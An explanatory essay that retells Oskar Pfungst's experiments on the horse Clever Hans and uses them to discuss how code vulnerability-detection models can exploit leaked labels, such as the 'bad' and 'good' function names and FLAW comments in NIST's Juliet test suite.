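# Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans and how to check whether a model is right for the right reasons

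## The horse, the code model and the question they share

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read German and tell the time. In the autumn of 1904, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans knew no arithmetic. He got the answers right by watching the questioner and stopping his hoof taps when that person made a tiny, unintentional movement.

Machine learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model scores well by using something other than what its makers intended. This is a practical concern for language models that look for security flaws in code, because programs are full of words that people wrote for human readers, and those words can reveal the answer.

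### The horse in the courtyard

Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher in his sixties. He had spent four years teaching the horse much as one teaches a schoolchild, using a counting frame and rewarding correct answers with bread and carrots. Around noon each day he showed Hans to visitors in a paved courtyard in the north of the city, and he never charged them.

According to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), the horse answered mostly by tapping with his right forefoot. He nodded for "yes", shook his head for "no" and for zero, and turned his head to show left, right, up or down. He also walked over to the person or written word the questioner asked for, or fetched a cloth of the right colour. Von Osten had translated nearly everything else into numbers. Asked for two fifths plus one half, Hans tapped nine and then ten. Letters were arranged in a table of rows and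 columns, and an "s" was five taps and then one.

To tap out a correct answer on any subject, the horse only had to stop at the right moment. If it could tell when to stop, it could answer questions about fractions, spelling and the calendar without understanding any of them.

Some people attributed Hans's answers to an enormous memory. Others looked for secret signals in von Osten's slouch hat, his eyes, or the hand he put in his carrot pocket, and a few proposed smell or rays from the brain. In July 1904 the zoologist and traveller Schillings arrived as a sceptic and soon got correct answers himself with von Osten away. This made deliberate fraud harder to believe, since Schillings would have had to be part of it.

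Thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September 1904 to settle that point. They included a circus manager, the director of the zoo, a veterinarian, a physiologist and Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute in Berlin. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while the circus manager watched his whole body. Nobody saw a signal. In their report of 12 September, they ruled out both tricks and "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar", and called for a serious investigation. Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, though the commission had not said so.

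In hindsight, the commission was good at looking for a signal but did much less to arrange trials in which no signal could exist. In one series von Osten stood bent over behind another questioner, out of the horse's sight, and Hans still made very few errors, but the questioner knew the answer. In another series Schillings gave the horse a number and left, and von Osten, who did not know the number, came back and asked for a calculation with it. The commission ran only five such trials. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result, which the members partly excused because Schillings had twice told the horse to repeat the number.

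Stumpf's institute took over in October. Stumpf suspected some kind of unconscious whisper rather than movements, since he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed. From 13 October to 29 November the group worked with Hans about four times a week, for several hours at a time. Stumpf's colleague von Hornbostel kept the records, and Pfungst, who worked at the institute, ran the experiments. Stumpf reported on 9 December 1904 that Hans failed whenever nobody present knew the answer, and that what the horse had learned in four years of lessons was to watch people.

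### Right for the wrong reason

The *intended feature* is the property of the input that a task should test, which for Hans was the sum in the question. A *cue* is other information that goes along with the right answer, which for Hans was the questioner's movement. An answer is *right for the right reason* if the intended feature produced it, and *right for the wrong reason* if a cue did. "Reason" here means whatever in the input led to the answer, not a thought the horse had or an explanation a model writes afterwards.

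A high score can't show whether a solver used the intended feature or the cue. Let y be the right answer to a question x, f(x) the answer that the feature gives, and c(x) the answer that the cue gives. Suppose that f(x) = c(x) = y for every question in the test. A solver that uses only the feature and a solver that uses only the cue then give the same answer to every question, so neither accuracy nor any other statistic computed from those answers can separate them. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the problem isn't due to chance. Even if the cue matches the right answer on only 95% of the questions, a solver that uses only the cue still scores 95%.

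To tell the two solvers apart, we need a question on which f(x) and c(x) differ, or on which the cue is missing. Von Osten's exhibitions included hardly any such questions. The person asking normally knew the answer, so the sum and the movement pointed to the same number. Thousands of spectators could therefore watch correct answers for months without learning which one the horse was using.

Similar cases occur in machine learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses Pfungst's result alongside an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. The classifier recognised pictures of horses almost perfectly because many of them carried a copyright tag, but no one could have told this from its accuracy. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech recordings from clinics, reports that earlier researchers had detected Alzheimer's disease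 with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings alone. This shows that the silent parts contained a sufficient cue, but not whether a model given the full recording would use the silence or the speech.

The difference matters once the model is used outside the test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that models relying on such shortcuts usually fail when the data change, especially when the cue had no causal link to the answer.

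### Names and comments in a program

Here is a short function, made up for illustration, in the programming language C:

```c
void copy_bad(const char *src, size_t n)
{
    char buf[16];
    memcpy(buf, src, n);   /* FLAW */
}
```

The third line sets aside a 16-byte buffer in memory. The fourth copies n bytes into it from wherever `src` points. Nothing checks that n is at most 16, so if n is 40, the last 24 bytes overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls n and the copied bytes can sometimes use it to crash the program or take it over. Adding a line such as `if (n > 16) return;` before the copy would fix the function. When someone asks a model whether this code is vulnerable, the missing check is the intended feature, meaning the one the answer should depend on.

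The function also contains two kinds of text that serve human readers. An *identifier* is a name that a programmer gives to a variable, a function or, in some languages, a class (a template for a kind of object). `copy_bad`, `src`, `n` and `buf` are identifiers. A *comment* is text for human readers, which C marks off with `/*` and `*/`. The compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the machine, discards comments and uses identifiers only to keep track of which thing is which. Renaming `buf` to `x7` in both places is therefore a *behaviour-preserving edit*, one that changes a program's text but not what the program does.

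Most names and comments allow such edits, but some don't. Renaming a call to `memcpy`, a function in C's standard library, breaks the link to the code that does the copying. Comments can matter too. One category of software weakness is called "Suspicious Comment", and *Juliet C/C++ 1.2*, a collection of test programs from NIST, the US standards institute, includes cases in which a comment containing the word HACK is itself the flaw, so deleting it changes the right answer.

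A model asked whether `copy_bad` is vulnerable should answer "vulnerable". It could have reached that answer by noticing that nothing limits n, or by noticing the word "bad" in the first line or "FLAW" in the fourth, and the one-word answer would be the same. Adding a repaired version named `copy_good`, with the check and without the comment, doesn't help, because a model that reads only the names gets both right.

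### Labels in the Juliet suite

Working programmers would not ship a function called `copy_bad`, but the Juliet suite, one of the best-known test collections, names and comments its programs in this way. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built the suite to test static analysis tools, which search source code for flaws without running it, and NIST distributes it. NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012) lists 61,387 test cases covering 118 types of weakness, including 4,968 cases of stack buffer overflow, the flaw in `copy_bad`. The later version 1.3, NIST's *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++* (2017), also covers 118 types. Each test case contains a flawed function and, with few exceptions, sound functions that do a similar job.

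The suite requires this naming. In C, the main flawed function must have the name of the test case followed by `_bad`, and its sound counterpart the same name followed by `_good`. The name of the test case usually includes the type of flaw. NSA had a good reason for the rule. It lets a script mark a tool's reports, counting a flaw reported in a function with "bad" in its name as correct and one reported in a function with "good" in its name as a false alarm. The guide warns that the programs are simpler than real ones and may inflate results. It doesn't list the names as a limitation, and they probably weren't one for tools that follow the flow of data through a program.

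*juliet test suite c 1 3*, a copy of the version 1.3 source code on Hugging Face, also contains the comments. One function whose name ends in `_bad` copies 100 numbers into a buffer with room for 50. A comment beginning with the word FLAW appears above the line that picks the small buffer, which is named `dataBadBuffer`. A second comment, POTENTIAL FLAW, marks the copying.

That second comment is a less reliable label than the function name, because it also appears in sound functions. One pair of functions in the same copy has identical bodies, down to the POTENTIAL FLAW comment. Both receive a buffer from elsewhere and copy a string into it with `memcpy`. Whether the string overflows the buffer depends on how much memory another function, in another file, reserved. One name in the pair ends in `badSink` and the other in `goodG2BSink`. A model that sees only these two functions and sorts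 them correctly, other than by luck, must be using the name or some other leftover label, since nothing else in the text differs.

Machine-learning researchers adopted the collection along with its labels. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Flaw Detection in Software Programs* (2020), for instance, maps Juliet's "bad" and "good" directly onto "flawed" and "not flawed". This is fine as long as the model never sees the words. In *ROMEO*, Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner (2021) warned of *label leakage*, where a model can exploit the accidental match between names and labels, score too well in the test, and then do worse on real software, where the match doesn't exist. They worked with compiled programs. Compilation had removed the comments but not the function names, so they replaced the local names with random ones between `lc000` and `lc999`. They kept library names such as `memcpy`, which a detector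 needs to tell what the code does.

They also found a leak besides names. In some groups of Juliet programs, the presence of accompanying functions alone was enough to distinguish a main good function from a main bad one.

Juliet is still used to test language models. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) draws its samples from version 1.3 and pairs each `bad()` function with its repaired `good()` version. This pairing exposes a model that answers "vulnerable" every time, but not one that relies on the names, for the same reason that `copy_good` didn't help above. The names therefore have to be removed as well.

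In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cleaned 100 Juliet programs more thoroughly before testing models on them. They removed the comments, renamed functions whose names hinted at the label, and replaced printed messages that revealed it. They also removed the markers OMITBAD and OMITGOOD, which tell the compiler which half of a test case to leave out. Deleting only the word FLAW would have left clues to the label in the function names, the printed messages and the markers.

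The programmer is in the same position as Hans's questioner: whoever typed `copy_bad` knew the answer and revealed it in the code, much as von Osten did through his posture. Pfungst separated what the horse could work out from what the questioner gave away. Someone testing a code model can try the same by removing the telling words from a program, or adding false ones, and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

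Testing a code model by editing names and comments is easier than testing the horse in one respect, because it is often possible to check that the edited program still does what it did. But the results are harder to interpret. The questioner's movements had no place in arithmetic, whereas an accurate name helps any reader, human or machine, understand what a piece of code is for. A model that does worse without names may have lost a cue or some legitimate help, or the edited code may be unfamiliar to it. Pfungst faced a similar problem in the courtyard, where he had to make sure that Hans wasn't failing just because the conditions were unfamiliar.

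## Blocking the horse's sight and hearing

In some of Pfungst's trials nobody present knew the answer, and Hans nearly always failed them, so he was getting cues from the people around him. Those trials couldn't show which sense he used, because a questioner with no answer in mind wouldn't give any cue, whether a movement, a whisper or a change in breathing. Pfungst therefore used questioners who knew the answer and tried to block one of the horse's senses at a time.

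Pfungst planned to test sight first, using very large blinders, the flaps that keep a horse from seeing to the side. If blocking the horse's sight made no difference, he would test hearing, which he expected to be harder because neither ear-caps nor cotton wool would reliably keep sound out. He would then test smell and the skin senses, and after them possibly some sense that nobody had yet identified.

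### The large blinders

The blinders measured 15 by 15 centimetres, and Hans did not resist when the men put them on. The questioner stood to the right of Hans, who could hear but not see him, and asked for a number. Then he stepped forward into view and asked for the same number again.

The questioner had difficulty staying out of Hans's view. Hans tried hard to see the questioner, and when anyone tried to tie him, he raved and tore at the lines, which he had never done before. In some trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner while tapping, so Pfungst put these in a third group, "undecided".

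In 102 trials, Hans answered correctly in 50 of the 56 (89%) where he had seen the questioner and 2 of the 35 (6%) where he had not. In the other 11, it was unclear whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 2 correctly (18%).

Hans wore the same blinders, with large flaps beside his eyes, and faced the same problems whether or not he could see the questioner. He was nearly always right when he could see the questioner and made mistakes when he couldn't, so discomfort from the flaps can't have been enough to spoil his answers.

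An observer who had just watched Hans fail might have been more likely to record the trial as "not seen", which would bias this comparison. Pfungst described no safeguard against this. The undecided trials are too few to change his conclusion. Even in the worst case for it, where every correct undecided trial counts as "not seen" and every wrong one as "seen", Hans was right in 11% of the "not seen" trials and 77% of the "seen" trials.

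The other doubt is that Hans struggled when he couldn't find the questioner, and his agitation could have caused some of the errors. The blinder trials can't exclude this, but Pfungst also had evidence from tests without blinders. Several experiments failed completely when the canvas of a tent separated von Osten from the horse. When the questioner stood in the feed-room next to the stall, the tests succeeded as long as the door was open wide enough for Hans to see him. Hans also became less accurate towards evening, as the light faded.

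As far as anyone could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count or the words he was supposed to read. He watched the questioner instead, but spectators hadn't noticed because a horse can do this with one eye and without turning its head. The dark iris also makes it hard to see where the pupil is pointing. Pfungst once stepped back to the horse's flank to make Hans roll his eye so far back that the white showed.

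### Two errors in the retelling

Popular accounts often attach these percentages to the wrong experiment. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives a success rate of 6% when von Osten did not know the answer, and 89% when he knew it and the horse could see him. Rickard's *The Clever Hans Effect* also gives 6% for questions that the questioner couldn't answer. In the blinder trials, the questioner knew the answer whether or not Hans could see him. Pfungst varied the questioner's knowledge in a separate series. The two series are easy to confuse because their results are similar: in the separate series, Hans read numbers off cards correctly 8% of the time when the questioner didn't know the answer and 98% when he did. But confusing them omits the blinder trials' finding that a questioner who knew the answer didn't help Hans unless Hans could see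 him.

Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get correct answers, because the signal to stop was a movement of the head. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of machine-learning research, instead describes Hans as relying on subtle facial expressions and failing when he could not see the questioner's face.

### Blinders that let the cue through

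Before trying the large blinders, the group held a slate in front of the questioner's face. Von Osten had suggested this because he believed Hans would not put up with blinders. Some answers were right and others wrong. When Pfungst repeated the test, Hans succeeded as long as Pfungst held the slate himself, but gave no correct answers when somebody else held it in front of Pfungst's face. Pfungst later discovered that raising a placard at the right moment was enough to make the horse stop tapping, so the slate had probably passed on the movement it was supposed to hide.

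Von Osten next fastened a kind of bolster to the right side of the horse's face, again with uncertain results. He finally agreed to blinders, but they were too small. He had also cut the straps because he thought they worried the animal, so the flaps stuck out at a wide angle and covered only the rear part of Hans's field of view. Hans may often have been able to peer over the edge.

The table compares the two kinds of blinders. Pfungst mostly gave percentages, and the numbers of correct answers follow from them.

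| Blinders | Questioner not seen | Undecided | Questioner seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 102 trials | 2 of 35 correct (6%) | 2 of 11 correct (18%) | 50 of 56 correct (89%) |
| Small, 108 trials | 6 of 25 correct (24%) | 28 of 39 correct (72%) | 36 of 44 correct (82%) |

With the small blinders, it was undecided in more than a third of the trials whether Hans could see the questioner, and the conclusion depends on how one counts those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see. On that count, Hans got 34 of 64 right (53%) without seeing the questioner. A horse that has to stop at exactly the right tap can't do that by guessing, so it would follow that Hans could answer without visual signs.

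Hans was right in 72% of the undecided trials, much closer to his 82% when he could see the questioner than to his 24% when he couldn't. If the undecided trials were a mixture of these two kinds, with the same success rates, he would have needed a glimpse of the questioner in about five out of six of them. Even the 24% may be too high for a horse that saw nothing, since the rate fell to 6% with the larger blinders.

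Other people drew the wrong conclusion. Schillings, the zoologist who had learned to work with Hans, got 50% correct answers with the small blinders, close to the 53% above. In August 1904, a General Zobel told newspaper readers that Hans answered correctly with his right eye covered. Pfungst attributed this to the bolster. A few days after Stumpf published his report in December, the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that Hans still answered correctly with blinders over his eyes.

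"With blinders" was therefore a poor description of what had been tested. Correct answers given after a cue is supposedly blocked are evidence of another source of information only if the block worked, and that needs a separate check.

### Distance

Questioners normally stood between 0.25 and 0.5 metres from Hans. In 70 trials, Pfungst had them give the usual signal from further away. Hans was accurate up to 3.5 metres. Between 3.5 and 4 metres, the number of correct answers suddenly fell by 60–70%. Between 4 and 4.5 metres, a third of the answers were correct, and beyond 4.5 metres none were.

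Von Osten, who asked most of the questions in these trials, believed they tested the horse's hearing. The results fit hearing about as well as sight, because a faint sound also fades with distance. The questioner's direction from the horse is more informative. The signal worked as well from directly in front of Hans as from the side, although he kept trying to turn his head for a better view. When the questioner stood directly behind him, Hans did not respond until he had turned far enough to see the questioner.

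### The case against hearing

Von Osten thought Hans's hearing was so acute that he could hear a question spoken only inwardly. Pfungst found this less absurd than it sounds, because the researchers Hansen and Lehmann had shown that a keen ear can pick up extremely soft whispers, even ones made with the lips closed.

To prove it, von Osten blocked the supposed sound in several ways. He closed his nose and mouth while thinking the question, held a placard in front of his mouth, or put lined muffs over the horse's ears. In 20 such tests, 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 others he left a path for the sound, for instance by closing only his nose or using thinner muffs, and every answer was right.

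Those results are as clear-cut as the ones from the large blinders, but they wrongly suggest that Hans relied on hearing. When Pfungst repeated both kinds of test, he always got some correct answers with the horse's hearing supposedly blocked, which astonished von Osten. Hans did just as well when Pfungst didn't think the question in words. Pfungst attributed the original results to autosuggestion, because von Osten knew which tests ought to fail and Hans was responding to him. In the failed tests Hans always tapped too many times, as he would if a questioner who no longer expected the right answer didn't make the movement that stopped him.

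Pfungst's expectations seem less likely to have produced the blinder results in the same way. Stumpf had begun the investigation expecting some kind of whisper. Von Osten was so surprised by the first failures with blinders that he flew into a rage at the horse, though by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as before.

Hans could answer silent questions, so the cue had to reach him while he was tapping. It wasn't a sound, because he still answered correctly when the questioner stayed silent during the tapping too.

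Loud sounds had little effect either. People tried to interrupt Hans mid-answer by shouting "Halt" or "Wrong", and succeeded in seven of 21 attempts. Pfungst believed the shouters had moved slightly without meaning to. When he shouted himself, he disturbed Hans in two of 14 cases, and a final ten attempts had no effect. Hans hardly ever moved his ears, which is odd for such a lively and attentive horse. It also made no difference whether the questioner held his breath or breathed on the horse's leg or body.

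Hearing did play a part when Hans had to fetch a coloured cloth from a row. He set off in the direction the questioner was facing, but could no longer see the questioner once he reached the row. A call could then correct him. In von Osten's 103 trials with cloths, Hans succeeded without any calls in 37%, and successes after calls brought the total to 54%. The words of the call didn't matter. Pfungst once turned his back on the row and asked for the orange cloth, and Hans went to the yellow one. Pfungst called out three times, and with each call Hans moved on by one cloth, from yellow to red to blue to orange. The evidence against hearing therefore applies to Hans's tapping and head movements, but not to his fetching of cloths.

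Pfungst tested 25 other horses to see whether they relied on spoken commands as little as Hans did. Three were cavalry horses that their squadron considered its most intelligent. Without help from their riders, none of the three changed pace on command while walking or trotting. When they were standing still, some commands made them start to walk, whichever gait the command named. The youngest did so in 67% of trials when he stood behind another horse, but in only 18% when he stood at the front, so he had mostly been copying the others. Pfungst regarded these tests as provisional.

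Pfungst never systematically tested smell or touch, because by then he had spotted the movements of von Osten's head. Von Osten also withdrew the horse before the group could finish every series. Pfungst regretted this, noting that other people had got different results from tests with ear-muffs and distractions. The blinder trials had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner to tap correctly, but not which movement he was looking for.

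### Krall's horses and the blind stallion

The main challenge to the visual explanation came from Karl Krall, a wealthy jeweller in Elberfeld, western Germany. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) recounts that von Osten contacted Krall in 1905 and that Krall inherited Hans when von Osten died in 1909. Krall taught two stallions, Muhamed and Zarif, by von Osten's methods and later added Hänschen and Berto. According to Krall, Muhamed could add and subtract after 13 days and soon worked out roots in a few seconds, which Hans had never done. Krall published his results in 1912 in a book of over 500 pages, and the psychologist Édouard Claparède called it the most sensational event ever in animal psychology.

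Berto was blind, so if he really answered correctly, he couldn't have done it by watching anyone's head. That still would not show that he could calculate, because a blind horse can hear, smell and feel. The critics asked for trials in which nobody knew the answer, which would rule out cues through any of the senses.

Krall mostly prevented such tests. He turned down three requests from Pfungst to study the horses, and admitted in his book that his own few experiments along Pfungst's lines had largely failed. His supporters reported successes, but according to Vezzani the conditions were usually poor. The best report came from the writer Maurice Maeterlinck. Alone with the horses, he drew three cards without looking at them and placed them in front of each animal in turn. He wrote that the horses tapped the correct sum.

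In March 1913 Claparède tested the horses in Krall's absence. They got nearly everything wrong, whether or not he knew the answer. This is weak evidence against Krall, because the horses didn't succeed under any condition. Krall could reply that the horses had to like a visitor before they would work for him. Pfungst had guarded against this kind of excuse by showing that Hans, with the blinders still on, answered correctly as soon as the questioner stepped into view.

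The Danish professional conjurer Faustinus Edelberg, who performed as Faustinus, got further when he studied the horses in 1913. An article by Müller reported his findings two years later. He became suspicious of Albert, the only groom at the time, when Albert immediately spotted a deliberate mistake in a fourth-root problem Faustinus had set. He then found that Muhamed answered only when the horse could perceive Albert, who was sometimes outside the stable and a considerable distance away. When Faustinus blocked the horse's view of the groom, the correct answers stopped. The signal was a slight shake of Albert's head, and once Faustinus knew it, he could make Muhamed answer correctly or incorrectly.

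Albert didn't need to be a mathematician, because, as Faustinus pointed out, there are easy methods for finding square, cube and fifth roots. For instance, the fifth power of a whole number always ends in the same digit as the number itself. Another observer, Karl Wigge, had also seen Albert give intentional signs. Vezzani suggests that a hidden groom could also explain Maeterlinck's result, but this works only if Albert could see the cards, and there is no evidence that he could.

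Krall and the zoologist Heinrich Ziegler replied mainly by attacking Faustinus. Ziegler called him a "conjurer and fortune-teller" and contrasted him with all the scientists who had seen no signals. The psychologist Friedrich Schumann answered that a conjurer was better suited than a scholar to catching a groom giving signals. He had a good case, since Pfungst's own investigation began after a commission of respected men had watched von Osten closely and seen no signals.

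The visual explanation held up for Muhamed, except that the signals were deliberate. Faustinus found that Berto and Hänschen also failed when they could not perceive the presence of Albert, the groom. He never discovered how Albert controlled them, and Krall stopped the investigation when he heard what Faustinus had found. Berto, who was blind, seems to have depended on a person just as Hans did, but nobody identified which sense he used.

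## Producing the cue on purpose

Soon after the blinder trials, Pfungst watched von Osten and discovered which movement Hans was looking for. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans put his right foot out and began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards. Hans then swung the foot back to its starting place, a movement that Pfungst called the back-step and never counted as a tap. Von Osten straightened up completely only after that.

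A questioner could give the cue without intending to. A person who wants to count a horse's taps leans forward to see the hoof, grows tense as the right number approaches and relaxes when it comes. Pfungst did this himself. He got correct answers from Hans before he knew what the signal was, and he noticed the jerk of his own head only after he had seen von Osten's.

The jerk was hard to spot. Von Osten kept moving back and forth, and his jerks were smaller than anyone else's, although the wide brim of his hat magnified them by about half. Schillings was easier to watch because he usually raised his whole trunk a little.

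### What would make it the cause

A movement that accompanies correct answers may not cause them, so Pfungst set out what else had to be true if it did. Von Osten had to make the movements every time Hans answered correctly. Other successful questioners had to make them in the same order, and the movements had to be missing or mistimed when an answer was wrong. A questioner who deliberately held them back should get wrong answers, and anyone who knew the signals should be able to make Hans respond at will.

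An observer can check the first two conditions just by watching, but to check the last two, the experimenter has to change the movement and see whether the answer changes.

Pfungst considered all of them met. Three men made the jerk but often too early or too late, and they had less success with Hans than von Osten or Schillings. The evidence on von Osten is less clear. During the timing tests described below, the observers recorded 13 correct answers without seeing any jerk from the questioner. Pfungst attributed one of these to a lapse of attention, because Hans had tapped fifty times and nobody could watch a head closely for that long. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the questioner did jerk his head.

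### Which came first

Some people doubted that the jerk came before the back-step. If the questioner relaxed because the horse had stopped, the jerk would be a result of the answer and couldn't have caused it.

To find out whether the questioner's jerk came before Hans's back-step, one observer watched the questioner and another watched the horse, each with a stopwatch marked in fifths of a second. Both started their watches at an agreed tap, usually the third. One stopped his watch at the jerk and the other at the back-step, and the difference between the watches showed which came first and by how much. The observers swapped roles and watches so that a slow hand or a stiff button wouldn't always favour the same result. Von Osten and Schillings thought the group was measuring how fast Hans tapped.

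The counts below follow from the percentages and trial numbers that Pfungst gave.

| Questioner | Trials | Jerk first | Same time | Back-step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfungst | 28 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Schillings | 58 | 52 | 4 | 2 |
| Von Osten, earlier series | 51 | 25 | 9 | 17 |
| Von Osten, later series | 59 | 37 | 13 | 9 |

The jerk clearly came before the horse's back-step for Pfungst and Schillings, but the order was not clear for von Osten, the horse's owner. In one early series of eight trials with him, Stumpf recorded the back-step first every time. Pfungst argued that von Osten's jerks were the hardest to see and that the observers needed practice. All three observers who timed von Osten did get more results in the expected order in their later series. Pfungst expected a third series to settle the matter, but von Osten refused to take part.

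Practice is probably the right explanation. An observer who missed the tiny jerk could easily have stopped his watch at the larger movement that followed, when von Osten straightened up after the back-step. But the observers also knew which order Pfungst expected, and someone who has learned to anticipate a jerk may press the button sooner, so the timings for von Osten are weak evidence on their own.

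Over 127 measurements, the back-step came on average 0.45 seconds after the jerk. Pfungst subtracted 0.15 seconds for the unavoidable error of the method and estimated the horse's reaction time at 0.3 seconds.

### Signals given on purpose

Pfungst thought the next tests removed all doubt. Hans tapped when Pfungst stooped, whether or not anyone had asked a question, and did nothing when Pfungst stood fully upright, whatever Pfungst said. The horse even started tapping when Pfungst bent down to write a note. Lowering only the head, with the body upright, started the tapping in 29 of 30 trials.

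Pfungst could also decide when Hans stopped. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but didn't move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

Pfungst wrote that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". The analysis was picking out the two movements that seemed to matter from everything Hans's restless owner did in front of the horse. The synthesis was making those movements deliberately, without the question or the arithmetic, to see whether Hans still performed. If Pfungst had picked the wrong movements, Hans would have stood still or tapped some other number.

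Blinders are a form of *cue removal*, which takes the cue away while the right answer stays the same. Removing the cue showed that Hans needed it, but not that it was enough to produce his answers. It also tested only the prediction that he would fail, and a confused or upset horse would fail too. Staying bent until the twentieth tap is *cue substitution*, which replaces the cue with one that points to a different answer. A horse that understood the request would have tapped 13, and one that was merely upset might have tapped any number. Only a horse following the questioner's posture should have tapped exactly 20.

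Pfungst also found that Hans tapped faster the further the questioner bent forward. Spectators had noticed that Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and many took this for a sign of intelligence, but von Osten bent further when he asked for a large number. When Pfungst leaned at about 20 degrees, ten taps took 5.2 seconds. At about 100 degrees they took 4.4 seconds, and intermediate angles gave intermediate times. In another 34 trials he asked for 20 and bent lower after the tenth tap, and in 31 of them the second ten taps were faster than the first. When the questioner counted aloud quickly but hardly bent, Hans tapped slowly and fell behind the count.

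Pfungst also worked out which movements stopped Hans and which didn't. Raising the head worked best, but raising an arm or the whole body worked too. Moving the head sideways, or forward and back, had no effect, and neither did any hand movement, even reaching into the carrot pocket. Schillings had concluded that Hans didn't use visual signs after failing to distract him with movements, but he had tried the wrong movements.

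Hans's head movements worked in much the same way. He nodded if an upright questioner raised his head slightly, and kept nodding until the questioner lowered it again. If the questioner turned his head a little to one side and then the other, Hans shook his own. A questioner could get "yes" and then "no" to the same question by changing the signal. Hans would bend towards the ground when asked where his head was, and look at the sky when asked where his legs were.

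Pfungst expected people to object that he had spoiled a thinking horse by teaching it to follow signals. He answered that he had first seen the signals in von Osten, and that Hans still performed for von Osten as well as ever. Von Osten had also produced one of the signals himself. He told Hans, "You are to count to 7; I will stand erect at 5", and tried this five times. Each time, Hans stopped when von Osten stood up. Von Osten thought this was a whim he could train out of the horse.

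### Two questioners with different numbers

In another experiment, Stumpf and Pfungst both stood to the right of Hans and each thought of a number. Hans tapped Pfungst's number in all ten trials.

Hans didn't simply stop at the first jerk he saw. When Stumpf thought of 5 and Pfungst of 8, Hans went past 5 and tapped 8. When Stumpf thought of 7 and Pfungst of 4, Hans tapped 4, but stopping at the first jerk would also explain that result. When Stumpf thought of 6 and Pfungst of no number, Hans tapped 35, apparently still waiting for Pfungst's signal. After Pfungst walked away, Stumpf asked for 6 again and Hans tapped it correctly, but Hans failed again when Pfungst came back.

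Hans could see both men, and both knew what they wanted, so this experiment could separate seeing a person who had the answer in mind from attending to that person. The blinder trials couldn't. Hans had to attend to the person as well as see him, and he attended to whichever man had more control over him when each worked with him alone.

Pfungst found that people other than the questioner usually had no effect on Hans's answers. He once gave Hans 21 problems without knowing the answers himself, in front of about twenty people who all knew them, and Hans got two right. A bystander could help only if Hans was used to working with that person or regularly got food from them. Some accounts of the case overstate the audience's part. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, for example, describes Hans as reacting to subtle cues from both the questioner and the audience.

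### Errors that match the questioner's

If Hans was following the jerk, it should also explain the mistakes he made when nobody was trying to mislead him. Many were off by a single tap, which spectators took for miscounting. Pfungst traced them to the timing of the jerk. Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last, so a mistimed jerk changed how he finished. If it came slightly late, when his foot was already rising for another tap, he changed direction in mid-air and seemed unsure of his answer. If it came later, he pulled the foot back just before it touched the ground, like someone catching a mistake in time. If it came later still, he couldn't stop and gave one tap too many. If it came too early, he stopped one tap short.

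The timing of the jerk depended in turn on how hard the questioner concentrated. Pfungst tried to get 10 with very little concentration, and Hans tapped 13 and then 12. When Pfungst concentrated harder he got 8, and when he eased off a little he got 10. Schillings showed the same pattern without intending to. On a day when he was concentrating well, 27 of 31 answers were right and the other four were each one tap short. On a day when he was nervous and distracted, 16 of 40 answers were right, 16 were too high by one, three were too high by two, and only one was too low by one.

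These cases are less convincing than the deliberate ones. Pfungst judged his own concentration, and for some of the horse's odder answers he seems to have inferred the questioner's state of mind from the error that state of mind was supposed to explain. In the deliberate test where he stayed bent until the twentieth tap, he had chosen the wrong answer beforehand.

The tests with coloured cloths are a check that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Hans went in the direction the questioner was facing, so he should have confused cloths that lay close together, whatever their colours. He chose a cloth right next to the correct one in 73% of his 63 errors with von Osten and 68% of his 64 errors with Pfungst. Random errors in a row of five cloths would land on a neighbour only 40% of the time, and less often in a longer row.

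Hans may have been unusual in being able to use the direction of a questioner's body as a cue. *The Responses of Young Domestic Horses to Human-Given Cues* cites later experiments in which adult horses had to choose between objects and couldn't use a person's gaze or body orientation. Hans, by contrast, had spent four years being rewarded with carrots for watching one man.

### Pfungst takes the horse's place

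About forty people had got answers from Hans, some at their first attempt. If the signal was a movement of the head, they must all have made it without instruction. In November 1904 Pfungst began testing whether people make the same movement when no horse is present.

Pfungst took the horse's role himself. A person stood to his right and concentrated on a number, usually between 1 and 10, and Pfungst tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw the signal to stop. He tested 25 people, including children of five and six, and none of them knew what he was looking for. All but two made the sudden jerk of the head, which seldom reached a millimetre. The two exceptions were scientists whose thinking Pfungst described as highly abstract, and one of them had repeatedly failed to get an answer from Hans.

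The direction of the jerk depended on how the person's head was positioned beforehand. People who began with their heads tilted back usually jerked them forward, and people who leaned to the right jerked to the left. Pfungst concluded that when the tension of waiting ends, the head moves towards the position that takes the least effort to hold. The jerk was upward in the courtyard because the questioners were bending down to watch the horse's hoof.

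Unlike Hans, Pfungst could write down what he had seen, and the questioner could separately write down what he had been thinking. In one trial Pfungst stopped at 3 and noted a slight upward jerk. The questioner had been thinking of 4 but noted that he had been too tense to get beyond 3.

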